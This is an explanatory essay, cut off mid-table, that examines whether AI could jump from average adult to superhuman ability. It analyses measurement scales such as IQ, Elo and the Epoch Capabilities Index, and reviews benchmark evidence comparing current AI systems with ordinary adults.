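# Could a modest improvement take AI from average adult ability to far above the human range?

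## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have debated for about twenty years what would happen once a machine matches an ordinary person in mental ability. Some hold that a small further gain would put the machine far beyond the most able human who ever lived. They reason that the gap between an ordinary adult and a genius looks wide only to humans, and that the two are almost side by side on a scale of all possible minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, gave the argument its best-known form in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

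If the argument is right, people would get very little warning. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander describes how AI might reach chimpanzee level in 2030, match an average man on 1 January 2040 and match Einstein the next day. According to *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, such a jump would skip the years in which AI is good enough to employ but still plainly limited. Alexander goes on to doubt the argument, and the AI Impacts piece rejects it outright.

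### Origins

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that everything from "village idiot" to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". Later writers kept his label "village idiot" for the bottom of the human range. Yudkowsky also illustrated the idea with drawings in his lectures, and he presented those drawings in the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*.

The first drawing is a horizontal line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. This is how intelligence looks in daily life, where people deal only with other people. In the second, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues to the right. Yudkowsky argues that the two humans are much closer to each other than either is to the chimpanzee, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus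 and a cerebellum and differ only by "engine tweaks". This argument is weaker than it looks, because a mouse has those parts too, as a commenter pointed out on Overcoming Bias, the blog where readers first discussed the essay. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

Bostrom suggests on page 70 of his book that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, according to the review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes at length a 2015 talk in which Bostrom added a timetable. He said AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot,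 but would pass Ed Witten, a celebrated theoretical physicist, "a few moments later".

The version that starts from the average adult, as Alexander's does, requires a smaller improvement than these, because it begins in the middle of the human range instead of at the bottom. It also differs from the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines and progress speeds up. Here progress could stay steady. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes a line of his, cited in Bostrom's book, about an "apparently sharp jump". The jump is only apparent because observers who treat the human range as the whole scale would see a leap where the machine had simply kept improving.

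### The four premises

Written out in steps, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI is at about the average adult's level on some scale that people and machines share.
2. On that scale, the stretch from the average adult to the best human is short.
3. The scale runs far beyond the best human.
4. A modest improvement in AI covers more than that stretch.

All four must use the same scale. If the human range is short when measured by brain design, and AI has reached the average human level when measured by exam scores, we can't infer how soon AI will pass the best human on either measure.

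Some philosophers deny that a shared scale exists. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that building one would require listing every type of mental task, deciding how much each counts, and combining the results into a single number. Different but equally defensible weights could produce a very different number for the same system. The problem is acute for AI, which can far exceed people at one task and fail at another that a child can do. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, "the average adult's level" has no single meaning for a machine, and the argument has to be made separately for each task.

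The gap between average and best human ability also looks shorter or longer depending on who draws the scale. On one that Alexander invented, a chimpanzee scores 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI climbs this scale at a constant rate and reaches the chimpanzee after five years, it gains four points a year and takes twenty-five years to get from average to Einstein. On Yudkowsky's drawing, that climb would take a day. Alexander's earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), written when he found the argument convincing, has another made-up scale, with rats at 10, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200, so the average human is slightly closer to a rat than to Einstein. He marked that scale as an illustration, and none of these numbers comes from a measurement, but they show how easily even a sympathetic writer can draw the human range wide.

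The usual argument for room above human intelligence is that evolution stopped where it did for reasons unrelated to any limit on thought. The essay *Plenty of room above us* mentions that neurons fire slowly and that the skull has to fit through a birth canal. This makes it plausible that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how much better they could be. Yudkowsky puts planet-sized computers and other science-fiction inventions on the right-hand side of his line, and he admits that this is reasoning from fictional evidence.

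In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) accepts that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between man and mouse. He denies that AI must therefore cross it faster. Researchers know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those that everyone shares, because the exceptional ones are rare. AI could therefore take longer to cross the smaller gap.

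Bostrom's own comparison raises a further difficulty. If Einstein is further from a superintelligence than from the village idiot, then a system that has just passed Einstein must still improve by more than the whole human range to become superintelligent. A short human range helps AI pass the best human, but it doesn't shorten the distance from there to "far above". The more room there is for intelligence above the human range, the longer that distance may be.

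### Average, percentile and standard deviation

"Average adult" here means the median adult, the person in the middle when a large group of adults is ranked by score on some task. "Average human level" can refer to very different performances unless the speaker names the group. On a bar examination, for example, the median adult would do badly and the median lawyer would do well.

A percentile gives a person's place in the line. Someone at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90 per cent of the group. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the scores spread around the average. Designers of IQ tests usually set the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so a score of 130 lies two SDs above average. Many human traits roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which about 68 per cent of people fall within one SD of the average. The rest of that curve gives these figures:

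| SDs above average | Percentile | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 84 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 99.87 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 99.997 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 6 | 99.9999999 | 1 in a billion |

Percentiles bunch together near the top. The move from the 50th percentile to the 84th is one SD, and so is the move from 99.87 to 99.997. Percentiles also stop at 100, which makes them useless for describing anything beyond the human range. If the curve held all the way out, the most able of eight billion people would stand a little over six SDs above average. (Real distributions often depart from the curve at the extremes.)

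The SD is based on differences between people, so six SDs could be a large or small difference in ability. Imagine a test of 1,000 problems, the hardest of which would challenge any conceivable mind, on which the average adult solves 500. If one SD is 5 problems, the best human solves about 530, and nearly half the test is beyond human reach. If one SD is 50 problems, the best human solves about 815. Every person has the same percentile in both cases. Yudkowsky claims that the world resembles the first case. He wrote in 2006 that human intelligence tests pick up "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

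### Human level and superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be far better than people at many of those tasks, because current AI already is.

Their bar for "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) is much higher. An ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. They picture tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of skilled work within one year.

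Bostrom's own definition, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It does not mention groups. A machine somewhat better than the best individual in every field would be beyond the human range but would not meet the DeepMind definition. Genewein and colleagues place a machine that only equals experts in every field between AGI and ASI. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a developer might get part of the way to ASI by running more copies, without making any of them more intelligent. This route differs from the one in Yudkowsky's drawing.

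### What counts as a modest improvement

A "modest" improvement can mean at least three things. It can be a gain of a few per cent on a score, as when a system that answered 80 questions out of 100 now answers 84. Whether that makes the system "five per cent more intelligent" depends on whether the scale has equal steps and a true zero. It can also be a small change in design, such as a revised training method, which is closest to Yudkowsky's engine tweaks. Or it can be a small addition of computing power or research effort, which is the sense that matters for Bostrom's "few moments later".

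Even in that last sense, "modest" is ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The same growth sounds modest when described as one more year of ordinary progress and large when described as a tenfold increase. At that rate, a single month adds about 21 per cent.

Running shows how the claim can hold if "modest" describes the change in design but fail if it describes the gain in performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the fastest runners at about four times the speed of mediocre ones over a mile. Their bodies have nearly identical designs, so a modest difference in design separates them, but a 300 per cent gain in speed is large. The similarity of their bodies also does not show how much training would turn a mediocre runner into a champion, or whether any amount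 would.

A reader made a similar point about minds in the Overcoming Bias discussion. She argued that humans are obviously close together and far from chimpanzees on a scale of the effort needed to design a mind, because evolution took much longer to produce the difference between humans and chimpanzees than the differences among humans. She found this less obvious on a scale of what a mind can accomplish, for instance in technology. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that the scales are different and that his case is less clear on the second, but he doubted that the results would differ by much. He wanted to rank minds by whatever generates accomplishments, because an Einstein locked in an asylum would accomplish little but be just as intelligent.

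AI Impacts doubts that a small difference between two designs means it takes little work to get from one to the other. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, and the broken machine then differs from the working one by a single part. That does not mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations may similarly account for much of the variation among human minds. As an extreme case, AI Impacts gives a brain-dead patient, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one. Nobody would infer that an engineer who could build the brain-dead patient's brain was close to building a healthy one.

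## What would "ten per cent more intelligent" mean?

Percentages make sense only on certain scales, and IQ, the scale most people associate with intelligence, isn't one of them. A ten per cent gain in IQ therefore can't describe the modest improvement that might carry AI past the best human.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its members debated for seven years and never agreed, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed resolving the disagreement by counting any rule-based assignment of numbers as measurement, and then sorting scales into four types.

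| Type | What a reader can learn from the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which individual or group | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order, with equal steps | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, with equal steps and a true zero | Length, weight |

Percentage comparisons only make sense on a scale with a true zero. Going from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number of degrees Celsius, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is an increase of 36 per cent. In kelvins it is an increase of about 3.5 per cent, and only this percentage has a physical meaning, because the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero.

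Stevens suggested telling the types of scale apart by changing the numbers and checking whether the scale still serves its purpose. If adding ten to every value loses nothing, the scale has no true zero. If squaring every value loses nothing, its steps aren't equal either.

Stevens listed scales of intelligence as ordinal, and said that psychologists try to make them approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the traits that psychologists measure usually exist in an amount that is large compared with the variation between people. He compared them to everyday temperature. A year's weather might range from −10°C to 35°C, but in kelvin that is a rise of only 17 per cent, from 263 to 308. If intelligence is like that, Yudkowsky is right that ordinary people and geniuses are close together. But Stevens had no zero to measure from, and he offered no evidence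 for the comparison.

Statisticians have long argued about Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the original criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get useful results by calculating averages and standard deviations on ordinal scales, which his rules forbid. This dispute is about which statistics researchers may use, and it doesn't give IQ a zero point.

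### Why IQ doesn't support percentages

To build an IQ scale, a test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks them by score and matches each rank to a place on the normal curve. The publisher then sets the middle of the curve at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points. If everybody's ability doubled overnight and the publisher rebuilt the scale, the average IQ would still be 100.

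It is doubtful even that IQ points mark equal steps in ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens classed raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval, with a question mark. Fifteen IQ points always equal one standard deviation, but each 15-point step represents the same difference in ability only if ability is normally distributed. The publisher's method makes the scores normally distributed regardless of how the underlying abilities are distributed.

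So a person with an IQ of 110 is "ten per cent above average" only in the sense that 110 is ten per cent more than 100. In the population, that person is two-thirds of an SD above average, at about the 75th percentile. The percentage also changes if the publisher picks different numbers for the middle and the spread. Here is someone four SDs above average on four such scales:

| Scale | Average adult | This person | Apparent advantage |
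|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, SD 15 (IQ) | 100 | 160 | 60% |
| Mean 500, SD 100 | 500 | 900 | 80% |
| Mean 1,000, SD 15 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 6% |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | 0 | 4 | Undefined |

In every row, the person gave the same answers and has the same rank, about 1 in 32,000. They are four SDs above average whatever numbers the publisher uses for the scale.

Even that doesn't show how much more this person can do. On the imaginary test of 1,000 problems, four SDs could be 20 extra correct answers or 200.

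### From 155 to 1,600

In 2023 Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT five verbal subtests from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test. They covered vocabulary, similarities between things, general knowledge, everyday comprehension and arithmetic. He left out a verbal subtest on remembering digits and the nonverbal half of the test, which requires eyes and hands. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, he reports that ChatGPT did extremely well on all five subtests, with the maximum score on at least two, and estimates its verbal IQ at 155.

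That is 3.7 standard deviations above average, a level about 1 person in 8,000 reaches. The publisher's sample contained 2,450 people, so it probably included nobody that good, and the figure depends on extending the curve past the data. The test also has a ceiling, so a system that already answers nearly everything correctly can become far more able without scoring much higher.

A deeper problem with giving a machine an IQ test is that the test relies on mental skills going together, as they tend to in people. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is usually good at puzzles too. Roivainen found that this didn't hold for ChatGPT, which couldn't give the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. He concluded that IQ tests alone can't measure some aspects of intelligence.

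Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, used the same figure of 155 in a podcast interview, Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* He put Einstein at 160 and the smartest person on the planet at about 210. He also said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5. He reasoned that another tenfold gain would mean an IQ of 1,600.

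An IQ of 1,600 would be 100 SDs above average. On the normal curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would be about 6.3 SDs above average, with an IQ of about 195. Even Gawdat's 210 would occur only once in about nine trillion people. The chance of a given person scoring 1,600 would be one in a number with more than 2,000 digits. An IQ score expresses a rank among people, and no possible population would be large enough to contain that rank.

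Gawdat's multiplication also fails when applied to the models that already existed. If GPT-4 had an IQ of 155, then GPT-3.5 had an IQ of 15.5, lower than all but about one person in 100 million, although it could write passable essays. If GPT-3.5 had an IQ of 155, then GPT-4 had already reached 1,550 when Gawdat spoke. "Ten times smarter" could still describe a change in a quantity with a true zero, such as a tenfold drop in errors on some task, but that would not justify multiplying an IQ by ten.

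A commenter in an online debate about the human range made the same mistake on a smaller scale. The commenter calculated that a person four SDs above average has an IQ of 160, and so is "1.6 times" average, while a person two SDs below is at 0.7 times, and took this as a sign that human abilities span a narrow range. Another participant objected that the 15 points per SD come from the way publishers scale the scores, and that nobody knows what percentage difference in ability they represent. The commenter accepted that this was a big open question. This calculation and Gawdat's, which makes future AI look impossibly remote, both depend on the publisher's choice of 100 for the average and 15 for the SD.

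### Percentage of correct answers

AI developers usually test their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and report the percentage that each system gets right. If we only want to count correct answers, this is a ratio scale, so 88 correct answers are ten per cent more than 80.

Test scores don't measure ability on a ratio scale. A student who fails every question on a hard physics exam may still know some physics, and on an exam with four options per question, guessing alone earns about 25 per cent. Extra correct answers don't represent equal gains in ability either, because questions differ in difficulty. The next correct answer might need a little more care or a skill that the system lacks entirely.

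Test scores also have a ceiling, so a system that scores 95 per cent can't raise its score by ten per cent, however much its ability grows. Near the top, the number of errors can be more informative. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent adds only 1 per cent to the number of correct answers but halves the number of mistakes.

The score also depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When it replaced three older tests with newer ones, the highest score fell by almost a third, from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. This drop doesn't mean that the best models had become less capable.

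### Elo ratings

Chess players have a scale with no fixed maximum. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed a system in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If *d* is the first player's rating minus the second's, the formula is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 100 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 0.64 per game, and so should score about 64 points in 100 games. A rating lead of 200 raises this to 76, and a lead of 400 to 91.

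On the Elo scale, every 100-point difference in rating multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by about 1.8, and every 400-point difference by ten, at any level of play. But the scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A "ten per cent" improvement therefore means different things at different levels. A player who goes from 1,500 to 1,650 should score 70 per cent against an opponent at the old rating, while one who goes from 2,500 to 2,750 should score 81 per cent.

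Elo points measure results in a particular game, and games differ in how strongly they reward skill. Even a big gap in skill produces a small gap in ratings if luck plays a large part, because the weaker player often wins by chance, while a small gap in skill produces a big gap in ratings if the slightest edge usually decides the outcome. An AI system rated a thousand points above the best human would almost always win, but we couldn't tell from the rating alone whether it played slightly better or vastly better.

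### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks have no opponent, but statisticians can treat the questions as opponents, which is roughly how item response theory works. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. They place students' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale and find the values that best fit the actual results.

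Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Apart from the slope, this is the same curve as Elo's.

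Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

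A gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, whatever the starting score. How much the gain matters in practice depends on the benchmark.

The index has no true zero. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and explains that Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers. On that scale, GPT-5 is 15 per cent ahead. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5 would be 67 per cent ahead on the same test results.

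Gaps in ECI points are more useful than percentages. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported an ECI of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. Calling this a 1.3 per cent lead would be meaningless, but we can use the two-point gap to estimate differences in benchmark scores. If Opus 5 scored 50 per cent on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, we'd expect Fable 5 to score about 60 per cent. On one as shallow as WeirdML, we'd expect 54 per cent.

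Epoch says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. This depends on the curve that Epoch chose. Suppose someone replaced every ECI value with a number that doubles every five points, and rewrote the formula to match. GPT-5, twenty points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would then have sixteen times its capability. Both versions would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, so we can't use those scores to decide which is right. The doubling version is plausible, because when Epoch launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR.

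The choice also affects how progress looks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers behind the index, finds that estimated capabilities have risen in a straight line over time, although the method uses no dates. On the doubling version, the same history would be exponential growth. The same data could therefore suggest that AI will cross the human range at a steady pace or that it will race through it.

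Researchers have to add people's test results to the index to find the human range on it. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this because a capability score is hard to interpret on its own. The lab cautions that a model at its "Domain Expert" level has matched experts' accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks, which does not mean it surpasses experts in every respect.

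A follow-up, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), explains why a single scale doesn't work for comparing people with AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. Ranking an average person above such a model wrongly predicts that the person will win on GPQA, and ranking the person below it wrongly predicts that the model will win on ARC-AGI. For its single-scale version, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which tends to make the AI models look better.

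The lab then fitted four separate abilities, which it called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks independently) and legacy question answering. As of late August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group in science, from average people to committees of experts. The lab attributes this largely to broad recall. In fluid intelligence, the best models ranked between the average person and experts in six of the lab's ten runs, and below the average person in the other four.

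Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so we can't even tell from the data whether AI has passed the average person on this ability. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark had a score. To get consistent ability estimates across runs, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

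### Levels based on the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to build a scale around people from the start. They define the level of a task by the share of the world population that could do it:

Level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

If the base B is 10, each step up in level divides the number of people who can do a task by ten. Everybody can do a level 0 task, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred can do a level 2 task and one in a thousand can do a level 3 task.

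The paper treats this as a ratio scale, on which percentages would make sense. That requires level zero to mean no ability, which is doubtful because a task that everybody can do still requires some. Suppose for simplicity that tasks sort people perfectly, so that someone at the 75th percentile can do exactly the tasks that at least a quarter of people can do. With base 10, the average person is then at level 0.3, a person with an IQ of 110 is at 0.6, and a person with an IQ of 160 is at 4.5. A ten per cent advantage in IQ becomes a factor of two, and a 60 per cent advantage becomes a factor of fifteen. Like IQ scores, these levels still come from people's ranks, but with different spacing.

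They do have one advantage over IQ, a written description of what a task at each level demands. The descriptions come from an earlier project called ADeLe and cover 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model reads each test question and rates it on all 18. ADeLe assumed a base of about 10 throughout, and Romero and colleagues set out to check this against human results.

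They used five sources:

- PISA, an international school test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for younger pupils
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests taken mostly online by young adults
- the UK Biobank reasoning test, which 168,415 middle-aged and older adults took
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States

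None of these groups represents humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how humanity as a whole would perform. For example, 19 per cent of the PISA sample could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his paces. The models were asked what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting. The researchers put such questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4, in 27 different wordings.

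The estimated bases differed widely. For "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs for a task, the base was about 32, so only one in 32 of the people who can do one level can do the next. For spatial reasoning it was about 1.3, so roughly four in five can. Knowledge was in between, at about 5. A machine that climbs one level in volume therefore overtakes far more people than one that climbs a level in spatial reasoning. Some of these estimates are fragile. In social reasoning, harder levels appeared easier for people, probably because the researchers had too few questions at those levels.

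The weakest part of the method is the extrapolation to the world population. The researchers couldn't check it directly, because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Instead, they gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. This worked very well on ICAR, where predicted and actual rates had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. On TIMSS the correlations were only 0.53 to 0.71, while using the subgroup's own rate as the prediction, without a language model, gave 0.83.

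The TIMSS correlation also varied by culture. It was about 0.59 for a cluster of mostly Western and English-speaking countries and about 0.02 for a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues expect better models to narrow the gap. But going from a school test to all of humanity, including babies and people with dementia, is a much bigger leap than going from one country's pupils to all the pupils who took the same test.

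The scale also has no level for tasks that no human can do, because their success share is zero. With base 10, the highest level is 9.9, for a task that only one of eight billion people can do. Romero and colleagues point out that people could define a unit of length by the average human foot and then use it to measure other things. That works because we can lay the same ruler end to end to measure things longer than any foot. For tasks that no human can do, someone would have to extend the written descriptions and decide how hard each new level should be without any human results.

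## Where does AI stand against the average adult today?

AI is far above the average adult at some mental tasks and below average at others, so whether the argument's first premise holds depends on how we combine the results. The evidence is also incomplete. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing tests cover only part of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people.

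Burnell's team at Google DeepMind proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tasks would cover ten areas, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For each area, the researchers would report what percentage of the sample the AI beats. This would come close to testing the first premise, but the example profiles in the team's report describe imaginary systems, and good tests of attention, learning and social cognition are still scarce.

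### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real systems on ten broad abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results and which most major IQ tests now follow. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system that passed everything would score 100.

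| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

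GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. A person can recall an address a friend mentioned this morning, or follow a rule a manager explained last week, but the models stopped learning when their training ended. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model reread a very long text each time it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this approach fails on tasks that build on days or weeks of earlier work.

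GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, judging music and avoiding made-up answers. On the speed tests, it got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but zero for the other seven, which included reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

Most adults would score well below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, a higher bar than having a college degree. Their sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the value of an integral. The average adult would probably fail both, but would easily remember yesterday's lunch. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore measures its distance from an unusually accomplished adult. It could have been closer to the average adult, or even ahead.

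*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose co-author Adam Khoja also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, compares GPT-5 with ordinary people on several narrower tests. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, people average 88.9 per cent. GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in August 2025. GPT-5 also scored below the human average on MindCube, a test of keeping track of one's position in space.

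Psychologists use a set of visual puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices to measure reasoning. The best models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures, but better than most people when given written descriptions of them. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' reasoning was already good and that their main difficulty was seeing the puzzles.

These results are more than a year old. If SPACE scores kept rising at the same pace, AI would have reached the human average around June 2026, but two data points are weak evidence that it did. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja has forecast a 50 per cent chance that a public model will score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

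It's also unclear how far psychologists' experience with these tests carries over to machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test can follow a strict, repeatable procedure and still measure different things in a machine and a person. A digit-memory test, for example, strains a person's attention but may only require a language model to look back at its input.

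### How uneven are the systems of 2026?

By September 2026, AI had nearly solved FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. The average adult couldn't solve any of them. AI is also strong in factual knowledge, and Romero and colleagues found that it reaches higher levels there than in other abilities.

AI has done much worse on ordinary computer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, on 108 jobs on a realistic desktop computer. In one job, the agent has to claim expenses through an outdated company website. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and deal with a new email that arrives halfway through. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

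The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. When the researchers released the test in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the 108 jobs. With credit for partly finished work, it scored 54.8 per cent. The same model had scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the original OSWorld test, whose median task takes a person about two minutes.

The agents were good at clicking, typing and writing code. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

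Many adults would fail some of these jobs too, since a few require specialist software for engineering or music. But noticing a new email takes no special training, and *OSWorld 2.0* finds that jobs people consider easy are often hard for agents. Newer agents may do better. Their scores aren't always directly comparable with those from June, because most systems then worked only through the screen, while some newer agents, such as the one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), can also control the computer by typing commands.

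AI's abilities are also uneven within a single profession. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 model budget and additional money for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

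The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on with the same approach.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in much the same way.

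The rejections put AI below good professional researchers, particularly at judging whether a piece of research has answered its question, but not below the average adult, who couldn't have written either paper or done the engineering.

AI struggles, however, with physical tasks that ordinary adults do every day. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out of their test because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. Anyone who counts household tasks as a test of intelligence will rate AI lower than these researchers do.

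### Below average, average or above average?

Whether such a system counts as average depends on how we combine its scores. Suppose we test an AI on five abilities. On each test, adults score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Before | After improving memory by one SD |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60 | 60 |
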